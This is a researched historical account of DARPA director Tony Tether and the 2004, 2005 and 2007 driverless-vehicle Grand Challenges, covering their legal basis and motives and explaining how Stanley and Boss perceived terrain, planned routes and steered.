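# Tony Tether and DARPA's driverless-vehicle contests of 2004, 2005 and 2007

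## Why did DARPA's director hold a race for driverless vehicles?

The DARPA Grand Challenges were three contests for driverless vehicles. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense, held them in 2004, 2005 and 2007. The first two were races across the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished in 2004. Five did in 2005, when a team from Stanford University won $2 million with Stanley, a converted Volkswagen. The third contest, the Urban Challenge, put the vehicles among other traffic on the streets of a former air base in California, and Carnegie Mellon University's vehicle, Boss, won. Tony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001 to 2009, started the series and was in charge throughout.

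The US government set up DARPA in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, and the agency later developed technologies that led to the commercial internet (New, 2002, *Defense research agency seeks return to 'swashbuckling' days*). DARPA pays companies and universities to do research and runs no laboratories of its own. Its programme managers, who usually stay four to six years, choose which ideas to fund. When Tether arrived, the agency had about $2 billion a year to spend, according to Semiconductor Digest's *DARPA's New Director Is an Old Hand in Science, Engineering and Technology* (2001).

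Before Tether became DARPA's director in 2001, he had headed its strategic technology office for four years. Roberts (2001), in *Rumsfeld names new DARPA director*, reports that he came to that post from the office of the Secretary of Defense, where he was director of national intelligence from 1978 to 1982. He sought the director's job in the mid-1980s, did not get it, and went to Ford. The main record of his second stint at DARPA is the agency's *Dr. Tony Tether*, the transcript of two long interviews he gave on May 1, 2007 and on February 13, 2009, a week before he left office. He talks freely in it and is sometimes imprecise about facts. Even his starting date appears as both June 18 and January 18, 2001. The June date is right, because Roberts reported on June 19 that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had announced the appointment the day before, and the Bush administration had not yet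 taken office on January 18.

### How Tether ran the agency

By Tether's account, Rumsfeld told him to restore DARPA to what it had been twenty years earlier, when its director was always close to being fired. Tether thought the staff were doing good work but without much excitement. His predecessor had let the heads of DARPA's offices decide how to spend their money, which Tether thought had created "separate fiefdoms". He moved funding decisions back to the director's office. Some office heads adapted and others left.

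He also wanted projects with measurable goals. He favoured "go/no-go" milestones, which were results that a research team had to reach by a set point or lose its funding. He had once hated having to meet such milestones himself, but he came to believe that people worked much faster when they could see the next one. In a race across a desert, the finish line is a public milestone of the same kind.

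University researchers liked this less. When Tether left, *Tether Era at DARPA Coming to an End* (2009), published by the Computing Research Association, which represents many computer scientists, called him "a target of frequent criticism" from universities and computer scientists. The dispute had become public in the spring of 2005, in the press and at a hearing of the House Science Committee. According to figures DARPA gave the Senate, its spending on computer science rose from $546 million in 2001 to $583 million in 2004, while the universities' share fell from $214 million to $123 million. Critics argued that reviews every twelve to eighteen months suited companies improving something they already understood and penalized research whose results nobody could schedule. They also complained that secrecy and restrictions on foreign students kept universities out of the remaining work.

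Tether replied to this criticism in the DARPA interviews. "We're not a research agency; we are a projects agency," he said in 2007, adding that professors who wanted money to look for ideas could apply to the National Science Foundation. In 2009 he singled out Stanford, Berkeley and MIT. He agreed that their funding had dropped dramatically, but said this was because they had grown used to living on their reputations and no longer sent in proposals. That doesn't really answer the critics, who held that DARPA's terms had driven the proposals away. It is also odd because Stanford, one of the schools he accused of running out of ideas, had won his race less than four years earlier.

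### What a driverless vehicle could do before 2004

DARPA had already paid for one driverless vehicle, the Autonomous Land Vehicle. In the mid-1980s this eight-wheeled machine, built by the contractor Martin Marietta, followed a test road near Denver at low speed. At Carnegie Mellon, the Navlab project fitted vans and cars with cameras and computers, and in 1995 one of them did about 98 percent of the steering on a drive from Pittsburgh to San Diego while a person worked the pedals. Ernst Dickmanns of the Bundeswehr University in Munich did similar work with Mercedes cars. In 1995 one of them drove from Munich to Denmark and back, mostly under computer control, with a safety driver at the wheel.

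In AFCEA's *Open Competition Accelerates Defense Innovation*, a magazine article from mid-2003, Thomas Strat, deputy director of the first Grand Challenge, described a much more modest state of the art, with demonstrations generally held on closed courses of no more than five miles. That is hard to reconcile with the drive from Pittsburgh to San Diego unless one counts only vehicles with nobody in the driver's seat. The desert race allowed only such vehicles, and its course lacked the painted lanes that the highway cars had followed.

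The organisers used waypoints instead of lanes. These were positions given by latitude and longitude that a vehicle had to pass in order. A vehicle that knows its own position from GPS satellites can work out the direction to the next waypoint, but it also needs sensors to detect boulders and ditches in between. The most important sensor was lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. If a pulse comes back after a time *t*, the object that reflected it is at a distance of *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, so an echo after 100 billionths of a second comes from an object about 15 metres away. Sweeping the beam from side to side gives a profile of the ground ahead, and a moving vehicle can combine successive profiles into a surface. Such scanners were scarce in 2003. John Nagle, who led one of the first teams to register, told AFCEA that five companies had left the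 business in a decade for lack of customers.

The third piece of equipment was DARPA's E-stop, a radio-controlled emergency stop that the agency supplied for every contest vehicle. According to the agency's report to Congress on the second race (DARPA, 2006), its staff followed each robot in a control vehicle, could use the E-stop to halt it from a safe distance, and recorded travel times with the same system.

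### The law behind the race

DARPA normally buys research by contract and needed permission from Congress to award cash prizes for results, which it received in 1999. According to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Prizes for advanced technology achievements*, this authority was due to lapse in 2003, but in December 2002 Congress extended it to September 30, 2007. DARPA could award no more than $10 million in prizes a year, had to advertise each competition widely, and needed the approval of the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics to award more than $1 million in any one contest. The 2004 prize was $1 million, the most Tether could offer without that approval. The Under Secretary approved a $2 million prize for 2005.

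DARPA tied its choice of driverless vehicles to a second law. Section 220 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001 (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 106–398*) gave the services the goal of bringing remotely controlled systems without crews into use, but set no penalty for missing it. Land forces would meet the goal if "by 2015, one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles are unmanned".

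Congress defined the systems as autonomous, semi-autonomous or remotely controlled, so a fleet that soldiers steered by radio would have met the goal, though people have often read it as a demand for vehicles that drive themselves. Congress also counted as "operational ground combat vehicles" only those the Army acquired through its Future Combat System, a planned family of new vehicles. Later accounts tended to omit both details. Ross (2003), in *Racing Without Drivers*, applied the one-third to all future Army battle systems, and Kash, in *R&D, DARPA style*, applied it to the ground combat vehicles of the armed forces as a whole. The Army's acquisition chief later conceded, in Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*, that the Army would fall well short even under these definitions.

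### Tether's own reasons

Tether hardly mentioned the goal in the act when he explained why he held the race. In the 2007 interview he began with DARPA's power to award prizes, which it had held since before he arrived and had never used. People sent him suggestions for prizes, but each time he concluded that he could simply write a contract for what they proposed.

Two motives together got a vehicle race past that objection. One was military, since self-driving convoys would take soldiers out of the trucks and roadside bombs would then destroy only machinery. The other was a worry about the supply of engineers. Tether thought young Americans no longer saw much value in science and technology, and he remembered what the race to the moon had done for his own generation. A car seemed a good substitute for a rocket because nearly everyone owned a car. Entrants could buy computers and sensors,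 and companies that supplied disabled drivers sold motors for working the steering and pedals. Entrants would still have to write the software, but an amateur with imagination might compete at that.

Only the second motive explains why DARPA offered a prize. DARPA could have contracted for a driverless truck. It had done much the same in the 1980s, and section 220 reserved $100 million for joint programmes with the armed services on unmanned aircraft and ground vehicles. But it could not contract for public enthusiasm, which is what Tether meant when he said he had found something "that we can't put a contract out for".

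Reasons given in 2007 for a decision made in about 2002 call for some caution, particularly the one about roadside bombs. AFCEA dated the idea to 2002, before the invasion of Iraq, where those bombs became the main threat to American convoys. Tether may well have wanted driverless convoys from the start, but the argument about bombs must have come later. The other motive has better support from the time. Colonel Jose Negron, the Air Force officer who directed the first race, told the magazine that Tether wanted to reach people whom the Pentagon's purchasing bureaucracy put off. DARPA's *Congressional Mandate*, an information sheet for the contest, also cited a law on prizes that promote science and engineering education as the contest's legal basis. DARPA's 2006 report to Congress relied on a neighbouring section instead, but the education law fits what Tether said about young people.

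### From Los Angeles to Barstow

Tether first wanted the vehicles to drive some 250 miles from the Los Angeles area to Las Vegas, preferably starting in Anaheim or the middle of Los Angeles. He sent Negron to find out which highways they could use, and Negron reported that the authorities would not allow the race on any of them. Tether then proposed closing the roads for a weekend, but Negron eventually persuaded him that this was impossible too. The start was later moved inland to Barstow, in the Mojave, although well into 2003 the organisers were still describing a route of 250 to 300 miles from Los Angeles. The course used in March 2004 was 142 miles long.

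In February 2003 DARPA rented a car museum in Los Angeles to explain the contest to possible entrants. Tether had feared that he would have to fill the room with people off the street, but he found a queue around the block. He remembered 700 or 800 people. Negron, speaking within months of the event, said that more than 400 came and that he had originally expected 50.

Tether put Ron Kurjanowicz, later his chief of staff, in charge of the second race because he "knew just how important it was" to get a vehicle to the finish. Kurjanowicz and one other person later persuaded a reluctant Tether to hold a third contest, which Norman Whitaker managed.

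### What the prize bought, and how DARPA lost it

A prize appeals to a sponsor because it pays only for success and only the winner. DARPA kept its $1 million in 2004. For the 2005 race 195 teams applied, and the 43 that reached the qualification event (the supervised trials that decided who could start) had more than 1,000 members between them. DARPA did not allow any team to charge its expenses to a government contract. Teams could use government-funded resources, such as GPS or software libraries, only if every other team could too. Universities, sponsors and the members themselves therefore paid to build the vehicles. Stanford's backers included Volkswagen, a venture capital firm and the maker of Red Bull.

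DARPA still spent about $7.8 million on the race besides the $2 million prize. The money went on contractors, visits to 118 teams, surveys of the route and its wildlife, a radio network across 500 square miles of desert, the E-stops and the lease of 30 pickup trucks. About 100 government employees also helped, but DARPA's list of expenses doesn't include their salaries. DARPA would therefore have had to pay about four-fifths of the known cost even if no vehicle had finished. Nearly $10 million is a modest price for five vehicles that could cross a desert, but Kash gave no calculation to support the suggestion that the same imagination would otherwise cost taxpayers billions. The arrangement also favoured well-connected teams. Leaders of small teams told AFCEA in 2003 that universities and large companies could far more easily afford expensive navigation units and produce detailed designs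 months ahead.

For the Urban Challenge, DARPA stopped relying on prize money alone. It awarded eleven teams grants of up to $1 million each, according to *Eleven Teams Receive Track A Grants, Prize Authority Revoked*, a notice from the Princeton team PAVE. PAVE also told its members in the notice that the winners would get only trophies.

The amendment notes in the U.S. Code show that on October 17, 2006, Congress extended the prize authority by three years, to 2010. The same section transferred it from DARPA's director to the Pentagon's Director of Defense Research and Engineering and the acquisition chiefs of the Army, Navy and Air Force. PAVE wrote instead that Congress had voted not to extend the authority, and New Atlas (2006) that it had expired. Tether attributed the transfer to jealousy inside the Department of Defense over the attention his races had won. He may be right, but his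 is the only account of the motive.

DARPA soon replaced the trophies with cash. On December 8, 2006, it announced prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $500,000, as socalTECH's *DARPA Sets Robotic Race Prizes* (2006) reported the same day. Under Secretary Kenneth Krieg, whose signature had always been required for any prize above $1 million, had approved them. Congress had not restored DARPA's own power to award cash prizes, and Tether was still complaining about its loss in May 2007.

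### Did the contests save DARPA?

Tether claimed that the races "really saved DARPA" from the backlash against Total Information Awareness (TIA), a data-analysis programme that DARPA began after the attacks of September 11, 2001. TIA was meant to combine scattered pieces of information that might together reveal a terrorist plot. Tether hired John Poindexter, who had been President Reagan's national security adviser and a central figure in the Iran–Contra scandal, to run it. Senators and members of the public feared that the government would read everyone's credit-card records. Tether denied that TIA did this and urged his critics in Congress to outlaw domestic use of the technology instead of stopping its development, but he failed to persuade them. He said Newt Gingrich came at one point to warn him that Rumsfeld was close to firing him.

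"I didn't do it because I needed a counter to TIA," Tether said in 2007. The dates support this reasonably well, since the idea of a race goes back to 2002 and the worst of the fight over TIA came later. But he argued that the races did have that effect, because letters from voters, which had been hostile during the TIA affair, were friendly after the races, and members of Congress noticed.

The dates are less kind to this part of the story. Congress cut off TIA's funding in September 2003, six months before the first race and two years before Stanley's win, so the programme that had endangered the agency was gone before any vehicle reached a starting line. The 2004 race did not help much at first, either. Tether recalled the reaction in Congress as "there they go again", with embarrassment over a best run of seven miles. He also gave a rival explanation for the recovery. During the TIA affair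 he went from office to office explaining what DARPA did, and he believed these meetings had made lasting friends. (In 2007 he counted more than 50 senators and at least 100 congressmen; by 2009 it was perhaps 60 and 300.)

Some independent evidence suggests that the races improved DARPA's standing. The 2005 event got wide and mostly admiring press coverage, and the Under Secretary had doubled its prize despite the failure of the 2004 race. But the claim that the races "saved" DARPA needs evidence that someone was about to close or cripple the agency and changed their mind, and Tether names nobody who did. The gravest threat he describes in any detail came a year after Stanley's victory. He said that within two days of Rumsfeld's departure in November 2006, the Pentagon's comptroller moved to take $800 million from DARPA's budget, and that Gordon England, the Deputy Secretary of Defense,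 stopped it.

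## Why did every vehicle fail in 2004, and how did five finish in 2005?

DARPA received 106 applications for its first race and qualified 15 vehicles after a week of trials at the California Speedway in Fontana. On March 13, 2004, the vehicles had ten hours to drive the 142-mile course from Barstow to Primm, Nevada. None got past the eighth mile. DARPA counts 15 starters, but Route Fifty's *Online Extra*, an eyewitness account, reports that two teams pulled out at the last minute, leaving 13.

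The course became difficult early. It had seven turns in the first three miles, and the road became narrow and steep at the fifth, according to AFCEA's *Racing Toward Robotics*. Only four vehicles got that far. Sandstorm, a red Hummer that Carnegie Mellon's Red Team had converted for an estimated $3 million in parts and labour, went farthest, covering 7.4 miles in 25 minutes.

### What went wrong in the desert

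A driverless vehicle can hit an obstacle, or it can stop or swerve for one that isn't there. Fixing one fault easily makes the other worse, because software that reacts to every faint sign of a rock will also react to shadows and weeds. DARPA already knew about the second fault from earlier trials, in which Larry Jackel, one of its programme managers, had found that vehicles would not cross shallow puddles or tall weeds.

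Sandstorm hit three fence posts in its first eleven minutes, although its sensors had detected all of them, according to the team's own report, *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2004). The software worked from a single laser scan line at a time and kept no map, so it placed an obstacle where the scan crossed the planned path instead of where the post stood. The controller that shifted the path also responded too slowly. The third post was reinforced, and Sandstorm pushed against it for almost two minutes before the post fell.

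Its run ended at a hairpin bend. A sharp kink in the planned path triggered a filter that discarded the laser data, and the vehicle continued on GPS alone. Position errors, the kinked path and a steering method that tends to cut corners put it 1.5 to 2 metres too far to the left. Its left wheels slipped off the trail, it got stuck on a rock, and the front wheels spun until the tyres melted. On the day, the team's technical adviser, Jay Gowdy, blamed sensors lost in a collision. The later report is more convincing, and puts more of the blame on the software, because it shows that the discarded laser data had classified the ground reasonably well.

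Some other vehicles reacted to harmless objects or lost track of where they were. One came to some sagebrush and went into reverse. TerraMax, a military truck from the Oshkosh company, veered slightly off its path after 1.2 miles, and the volume of sensor data overwhelmed its operating system. After a reboot, it could not locate itself on the route and backed up to try to do so.

Other failures had little to do with perception. The Golem Group had limited its pickup to half throttle, and after 5.2 miles the truck stalled on a hill that needed more. The brakes on Virginia Tech's vehicle locked at the start.

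Route Fifty's *Robot rally puts the pitfalls of autonomous vehicles on display* (2004) reported that no entry "got much past the starting line". Tether told reporters that "it didn't matter to us if anybody completed the course", and valued the teams' research at four or five times what the race had cost. His apparent indifference is hard to take entirely at face value, because he later recalled the embarrassment in Congress and chose his next race manager with the aim of getting a vehicle to finish. But he had some reason for optimism, since several of the failures had simple causes, and Gowdy conceded that a two-person team, Digital Auto Drive, had nearly equalled the far richer Red Team.

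### Choosing the field for 2005

DARPA announced a second race less than three months later. It had picked the 25 finalists of 2004 from about 100 written technical submissions, according to TechNewsWorld, but this time it wanted to see the vehicles move. Of the 195 teams that applied, 160 were new, and 136 sent a five-minute video of their vehicle at work. In May 2005 DARPA sent two officials to each of 118 teams to watch its vehicle make three runs over a 200-metre course with turns and obstacles. The agency invited 40 teams to the qualification event and added three more after a second round of visits in August.

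The event took place at the same speedway, on a test course with a narrow gate, a steep slope, a vehicle to pass and a 100-foot tunnel that blocked GPS signals. Twenty-three of the 43 vehicles completed at least one run, and DARPA sent 23 finalists to Primm. DARPA later found that scores at every stage correlated with performance in the race, which suggests that the officials were measuring the right things. The stages probably also helped the teams, since they worked much like the milestones Tether favoured. Teams needed a self-driving vehicle by the spring and couldn't leave obstacle avoidance until the autumn.

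The race on October 8, 2005, ran for 132 miles and started and finished at Primm. DARPA closed the area to the teams from late July and disclosed the route only two hours before the start. The course began on a dry lake bed, and its worst part, a steep descent beside a sheer drop at Beer Bottle Pass, came near the end. DARPA pointed out that all but one of the 23 vehicles beat the best distance of 2004. This popular comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the first seven miles were easier in 2005. The easier start does not diminish the achievement of the vehicles that got down the pass.

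| Place | Team | Vehicle | Average speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stanford Racing Team | Stanley | 19.1 |
| 2 | Red Team (Carnegie Mellon) | Sandstorm | 18.6 |
| 3 | Red Team Too (Carnegie Mellon) | H1ghlander | 18.2 |
| 4 | Gray Team (Metairie, Louisiana) | Gray Team's entry | 17.5 |
| 5 | Team TerraMax (Oshkosh) | TerraMax | 10.2 |

Stanley took 6 hours, 53 minutes and 58 seconds, according to its team. Carnegie Mellon Today's *Sandstorm and H1ghlander Take Second and Third in DARPA Grand Challenge* gives 7 hours, 4 minutes and 50 seconds for Sandstorm and 7 hours and 14 minutes for H1ghlander. TerraMax needed almost 13 hours, so only four vehicles beat the ten-hour limit. DARPA halted TerraMax at sunset, left it in the desert overnight with its engine running, and let it finish in the morning.

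### How Stanley found ground it could drive on

DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could manage the whole course. Stanford's team therefore left its diesel Volkswagen Touareg largely as it was and treated the race as a software problem. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes about 30 programs running at once on three computers in the boot.

DARPA's route file listed 2,935 waypoints, with a speed limit and a corridor width for each stretch. The corridor was 3 to 30 metres wide, and a vehicle that strayed far outside it risked disqualification. A program smoothed the waypoints into a drivable curve in about 20 seconds. During the race, another program combined readings from GPS, motion sensors and wheel speeds 100 times a second to estimate the car's position and tilt.

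Five laser scanners on the roof pointed forward at slightly different downward angles. Each sweep measured 181 distances. The software sorted the points into a grid seen from above and marked each cell as drivable, blocked or unknown. In the simplest version, it marked a cell as blocked if two nearby points differed in height by more than a threshold, such as 15 centimetres.

This version worked badly because the software needs the car's tilt to turn a distance into a height. If the estimate of the car's pitch is wrong by 0.5 degrees, the error in height at 20 metres is 20 × tan 0.5°, or about 17 centimetres. When one laser measures a patch of flat road before the error arises and another measures it afterwards, the two points appear to differ in height by more than the threshold, and the map shows an obstacle on an empty road. On Stanford's reference data, the simple test marked 12.6 percent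 of drivable ground as blocked. Preventing this required more accurate navigation units, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Thrun and colleagues noticed that the false heights were not random. They grew with the time between the two measurements, because the tilt estimate drifts gradually and two points measured at nearly the same moment share almost the same error. The team therefore treated the height difference as uncertain, with a variance proportional to the time between the scans, and marked a cell as blocked only if

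P(|*z*₁ − *z*₂| > *δ*) > *α*

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the heights of two nearby points, *δ* is the height threshold and *α* is the probability required before the software accepts the obstacle as real.

Take the false step of 17 centimetres again, with *δ* at 15 centimetres and *α* at 0.95. If the scans are so close in time that the standard deviation of the error is only 1 centimetre, the probability that the step really exceeds 15 centimetres is about 0.98, and the cell is blocked. If more time has passed and the standard deviation is 10 centimetres, the probability falls to about 0.58, and the cell stays open. (The paper offers 0.05 as an example of *α*. Read literally, that would produce more false alarms as the error grew, so it is presumably the permitted chance of being wrong, which corresponds to 0.95 here.)

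The team used human driving to set the test's height threshold, required probability and rate of drift. Someone drove the car over ground free of obstacles, and the software labelled every cell under the car as drivable and a strip on either side as blocked. It then changed one parameter at a time, kept each change that made the map agree better with the labels, and repeated this in ever smaller steps.

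With the error model and the learned parameters together, the share of drivable ground wrongly marked as blocked fell from 12.6 percent to 0.002 percent on separate test data. The software might simply have been reporting fewer obstacles, including real ones, but when Thrun and colleagues checked the strips beside the road, the share marked as blocked had hardly changed, from 22.6 to 22.0 percent. This is reassuring, but most of the ground in those strips was flat and drivable, so the result doesn't show how many real rocks the software missed.

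### How Stanley chose its speed and steering

The lasers detected obstacles reliably to about 22 metres, which was enough for 25 mph. The team estimated from the 2004 course that it would need to reach 35 mph, so it used a colour camera to see farther. The software learned the colours of a patch of ground in the camera image that the lasers had identified as drivable, then looked for connected areas of similar colour farther ahead, often out to 70 metres. Because it kept relearning, it could adjust from pavement to grass in less than a second.

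The camera was not accurate enough to steer by, so the team used it only to set the speed. In tests on the 2004 course, this method recognised only 69 percent of the drivable surface beyond 50 metres on flat desert roads, and 55 percent on mountain roads. If the camera found no clear road for 40 metres ahead, the car slowed to 25 mph and relied on the lasers. A false alarm from the camera therefore delayed the car slightly, but could not steer it into a ditch.

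Steering started from the observation that most obstacles on a desert road lie along its edges, so a car in the middle avoids them without having to detect them. Ten times a second, the planner compared paths that shifted the car left or right by various amounts, some gently and some as a swerve. It gave each a penalty for crossing obstacles, leaving DARPA's corridor or departing from the centre of the road, and took the path with the lowest total. A second program turned that path into an angle for the front wheels:

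*θ* = *ψ* + arctan(*kx*/*u*)

*ψ* is the angle between the car and the path, *x* is the distance of the front wheels from the path, *u* is the speed and *k* sets how strongly the car corrects. With *k* equal to 1 per second, an error of half a metre adds about 6 degrees of steering at 5 metres per second and about 3 degrees at 10. For small errors, the distance from the path shrinks exponentially with time, as *e*^(−*kt*).

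Stanley slowed on steep slopes and after hitting a bump, then regained speed gradually, because the team assumed that one rut often means more. The team again used a recording of a human driver to learn how much shaking to allow and how quickly to speed up again. In the race, rough or steep ground limited Stanley's speed over 18.1 percent of the distance, and the camera limited it over 13.1 percent. Without the camera, the team would have had to limit the car to 25 mph throughout, and it estimated that Stanley would then have finished in about 7 hours and 5 minutes, almost exactly Sandstorm's time.

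False obstacles remained a problem during the race. Laser data stalled 17 times early on, for up to 1.1 seconds, and the resulting timing errors put phantom obstacles on the map. Stanley swerved noticeably four times and once drove onto the roadside bank, which was luckily drivable. Extensive testing also helped. In December 2004 the car went about a mile between failures that required a human to intervene. By July 2005 it went 20 miles, and it had no such failures in the last 418 miles before the qualification event.

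### Carnegie Mellon's planned route

Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* reported that many teams simply copied DARPA's route file to their robots. Carnegie Mellon used the time before the start to plan a more detailed path. For the 2004 race it had collected about 650 gigabytes of maps, aerial photographs and elevation data, and sent people out to record the positions of trails. After some 1,000 hours of correcting road maps, the team concluded that it could not perfect the map of the whole region, but could perfect a narrow strip along the route once DARPA had disclosed it. A computer drafted the path, 14 people each corrected a section against the imagery, and supervisors adjusted the speeds to reach a target finishing time. The vehicle then needed its sensors only for local corrections. The team kept this approach for 2005.

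With a detailed plan, a vehicle can anticipate a bend long before its sensors detect it, but the plan can be wrong. In 2004 Sandstorm hit a boulder because its planned path ran about a metre left of the centre of the road, in a corridor that the planners had allowed to narrow to one metre. Its sensors had detected the boulder, but the software could not leave the corridor to avoid it. Overbot, a rival team that carried no stored maps, argued that teams with terrain data had tended to hit obstacles missing from their maps. Sandstorm's collision only partly supports that argument, since the software would have avoided the boulder if the plan had left more room.

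Stanford relied more on what the car measured as it drove. In Beer Bottle Pass, Stanley drove an average of 66 centimetres to the right of the centre of DARPA's corridor, and Thrun and colleagues suspected that driving along the centre would have been fatal in many places. But Carnegie Mellon also got two vehicles down the pass. One of them, Sandstorm, took less than 3 percent longer than Stanley to finish the race, so the result does not show that Stanford's method was better.

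### H1ghlander's engine

Carnegie Mellon's better hope had been H1ghlander, a newer Hummer that started first. It began to lose engine power during the race, and at mile 101.5 DARPA paused it so that Stanley could pass. The cause was unknown for twelve years. Robohub's *DARPA challenge mystery solved and how to handle Robocar failures* (2017) reports that the trouble came from a small electronic controller for the fuel injectors, which may have been damaged when H1ghlander rolled over. Pressing on the controller made the engine lose power or stop.

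The failure of this part may well have decided the race. H1ghlander finished about 20 minutes behind Stanley (Robohub's figure of 11 minutes is Stanley's lead over Sandstorm), so the fault changed the winner only if it slowed H1ghlander by more than that. No measurement of the lost time settles the matter, but H1ghlander should have finished well ahead of Sandstorm without the fault. Watzman quoted a description of Sandstorm as "a surprising second" because of its cautious strategy, yet it beat H1ghlander by nine minutes. On the other hand, Stanley had already taken the lead on elapsed time by about mile 75, when it was still behind H1ghlander on the road, though the engine trouble may have started by then. Without the fault, a Carnegie Mellon win seems at least as likely as not. That would have changed who received the $2 million, but several vehicles would still have shown that they could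 cross the desert.

Stanley came closest to dealing with traffic when it passed H1ghlander. DARPA stopped the slower vehicle whenever one robot caught another, so Stanley only had to drive around a stationary obstacle. Thrun and colleagues wrote that their car could not navigate among moving vehicles and that its software could not tell tall grass from rocks. No vehicle had to work out which roads to take, because the waypoints set the route.

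## What did the 2007 Urban Challenge test, and how did Boss win it?

Tether told DARPA's interviewer in 2009 that he had been reluctant to hold a third contest because he thought one should know when to stop. Kurjanowicz and a colleague persuaded him by pointing out that every vehicle so far had driven alone, past stationary obstacles. Nobody had shown that a robot could drive among other moving cars. Tether agreed that such a test would complete the series, but as the date approached he regretted agreeing. The plan put robots, human drivers and officials writing traffic tickets on the same streets, and he feared that somebody would be badly hurt.

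DARPA held the Urban Challenge on November 3, 2007, at the former George Air Force Base in Victorville, California, where an empty housing area provided streets, intersections and parking lots. The vehicles had to complete a mock supply mission of about 60 miles and follow California's traffic rules. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* reports that 150 officials judged them using the state's driver handbook. DARPA converted violations into time penalties, so a fast but reckless vehicle could lose to a slower one.

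### Funding and selection

Teams could enter on either of two tracks. DARPA awarded eleven grants on Track A, and teams on Track B funded themselves. The grants could total $11 million, about three times the prize money, so DARPA was now mostly paying for work in advance.

At least three of the six finishers had DARPA's support. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008), which describes Boss, acknowledges a DARPA contract. The MIT and Cornell teams do the same in their joint paper, *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008). Boss's team, Tartan Racing, also drew on industry, combining Carnegie Mellon with General Motors, Caterpillar, Continental and Intel.

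DARPA staff visited 53 of the 89 teams that applied and watched their vehicles pass stopped cars and handle simple intersections. DARPA says it invited 35 teams to the qualification event, while Urmson and colleagues give 36. For eight days the vehicles drove three courses on the base. One required them to merge into and turn across dense two-way traffic between concrete barriers. Another ran 2.8 miles past parked cars and road obstacles and included a parking space between two cars. The third had four-way stops and blocked roads. Traffic drivers honked to alert officials to aggressive robots, and a robot hit one of their cars, according to DARPA.

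Boss made mistakes here too. On the merging course it stopped for about 20 seconds and then crossed the centre line, because the team had drawn some lanes wrongly on its map and the software predicted that oncoming cars would enter Boss's lane. Later it got stuck for about a minute because the software treated a cloud of dust from Boss's wheels as a solid obstacle. DARPA still ranked it first among the 11 finalists.

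A day or two before the race, the finalists received a digital map of the course with the coordinates of its lanes, intersections, stop lines and parking spaces. Five minutes before each launch, DARPA gave them a second file listing the checkpoints to visit, in order. This time the software had to choose which streets to take.

DARPA added 30 Ford Tauruses with safety cages and professional drivers. As in the desert, a chase vehicle with an E-stop followed each robot. Urmson and colleagues counted about 50 human-driven traffic cars, but that figure is probably the total number of vehicles on the course. Thirty Tauruses, 11 robots and 11 chase vehicles make 52, which fits DARPA's statement that more than 50 vehicles were on the course.

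### How Boss chose its route and its path

Boss was a 2007 Chevrolet Tahoe with ten processors in the back. A rotating lidar with 64 lasers scanned all around it to about 70 metres, and other lidars and radars reached farther. Tartan Racing mounted a radar and a lidar above each front door that could swivel to scan a side street. The team relied mainly on lidar and radar because it thought direct measurements of distance and speed would matter more than camera images, which are richer but harder to interpret.

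The planning software had three layers. The top one turned DARPA's map into a network of waypoints and gave each legal move between them a weight based on driving time, distance and difficulty. It then calculated the route with the lowest total weight from every waypoint to the next checkpoint, so if Boss missed a turn, the best route from its new position was available at once.

When Boss found a road blocked, the software added a penalty to the cost of that road, and the penalty shrank with time:

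*c* = *p* · 2^(−*a*/*h*)

Here *p* is the initial penalty, *a* is the time since Boss last detected the blockage and *h* is the time in which the penalty halves. Suppose the penalty starts at 32 minutes and the detour takes 4 minutes longer than the blocked road. After three halvings the penalty is 4 minutes, and from then on the software sends the car back to check whether the road has reopened. Urmson and colleagues admit that the car can keep returning to a road that never reopens.

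The middle layer made driving decisions, such as when to change lanes. It kept a distance of one car length for every 10 mph of speed. On a road with several lanes in the same direction, it picked the gap in traffic farthest forward, to save time. On a two-way road, where passing a stopped car meant driving on the wrong side, it picked the nearest gap, to return to its own lane quickly.

To cross or join moving traffic from a stop, the software compared the time Boss needed with the time it had. For crossing a lane, the time needed was

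*T*(required) = *T*(action) + *T*(delay) + *T*(spacing)

or the time to drive across, plus the delay in the system, plus a safety margin of about a second. The time available was the approaching car's distance divided by its speed, with an allowance for error in the speed. Say that Boss needs 5 seconds to cross and the delay is half a second, which makes 6.5 seconds in all. A car 80 metres away at 13 metres per second (about 30 mph) will arrive in 6.2 seconds, so Boss waits. If the car is 100 metres away it will arrive in 7.7 seconds, and Boss can go once the gap has stayed long enough for a full second. That last condition guarded against a car that the sensors had lost for a moment.

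The bottom layer found a path the car could physically follow. On roads it worked much like Stanley's planner, comparing paths that ended at different distances to the left and right of the lane's centre. It calculated a gentle and a sharp version of each and scored them for closeness to obstacles, smoothness and distance from the centre line. In parking lots, which have no lanes, a different planner searched through combinations of position, heading and speed, working backwards from the parking space. It produced a rough plan quickly and improved it while time allowed.

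All this depended on determining which lane Boss was in, and GPS was not accurate enough to do that. The team mapped the shapes of the roads from aerial photographs, and downward-pointing lasers detected the painted lane markings by their brightness. The software compared the markings with the map and corrected its estimate of the car's position. During the race this correction exceeded half a metre for more than 16 minutes and peaked at 2.5 metres. Without it, Boss would probably have spent a good part of the race in the wrong lane or off the road.

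Boss's software identified other vehicles by their location and recent movement. It made no attempt to recognise a car by its appearance, so Boss would wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car. An object on a road or in a parking lot counted as a vehicle if it had recently moved for about 0.4 seconds. It kept that status until it had stood still for around 10 seconds, which covered most cars waiting at a stop line. The software predicted that vehicles on roads would follow their lanes, and considered several possible paths wherever a driver had a choice.

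### A four-way stop

Tether's "nightmare" was that several robots would reach a four-way stop together. He recalled that this happened within minutes of the start, and that each robot went in its turn. The contest's rules gave the right of way to the vehicle that arrived first.

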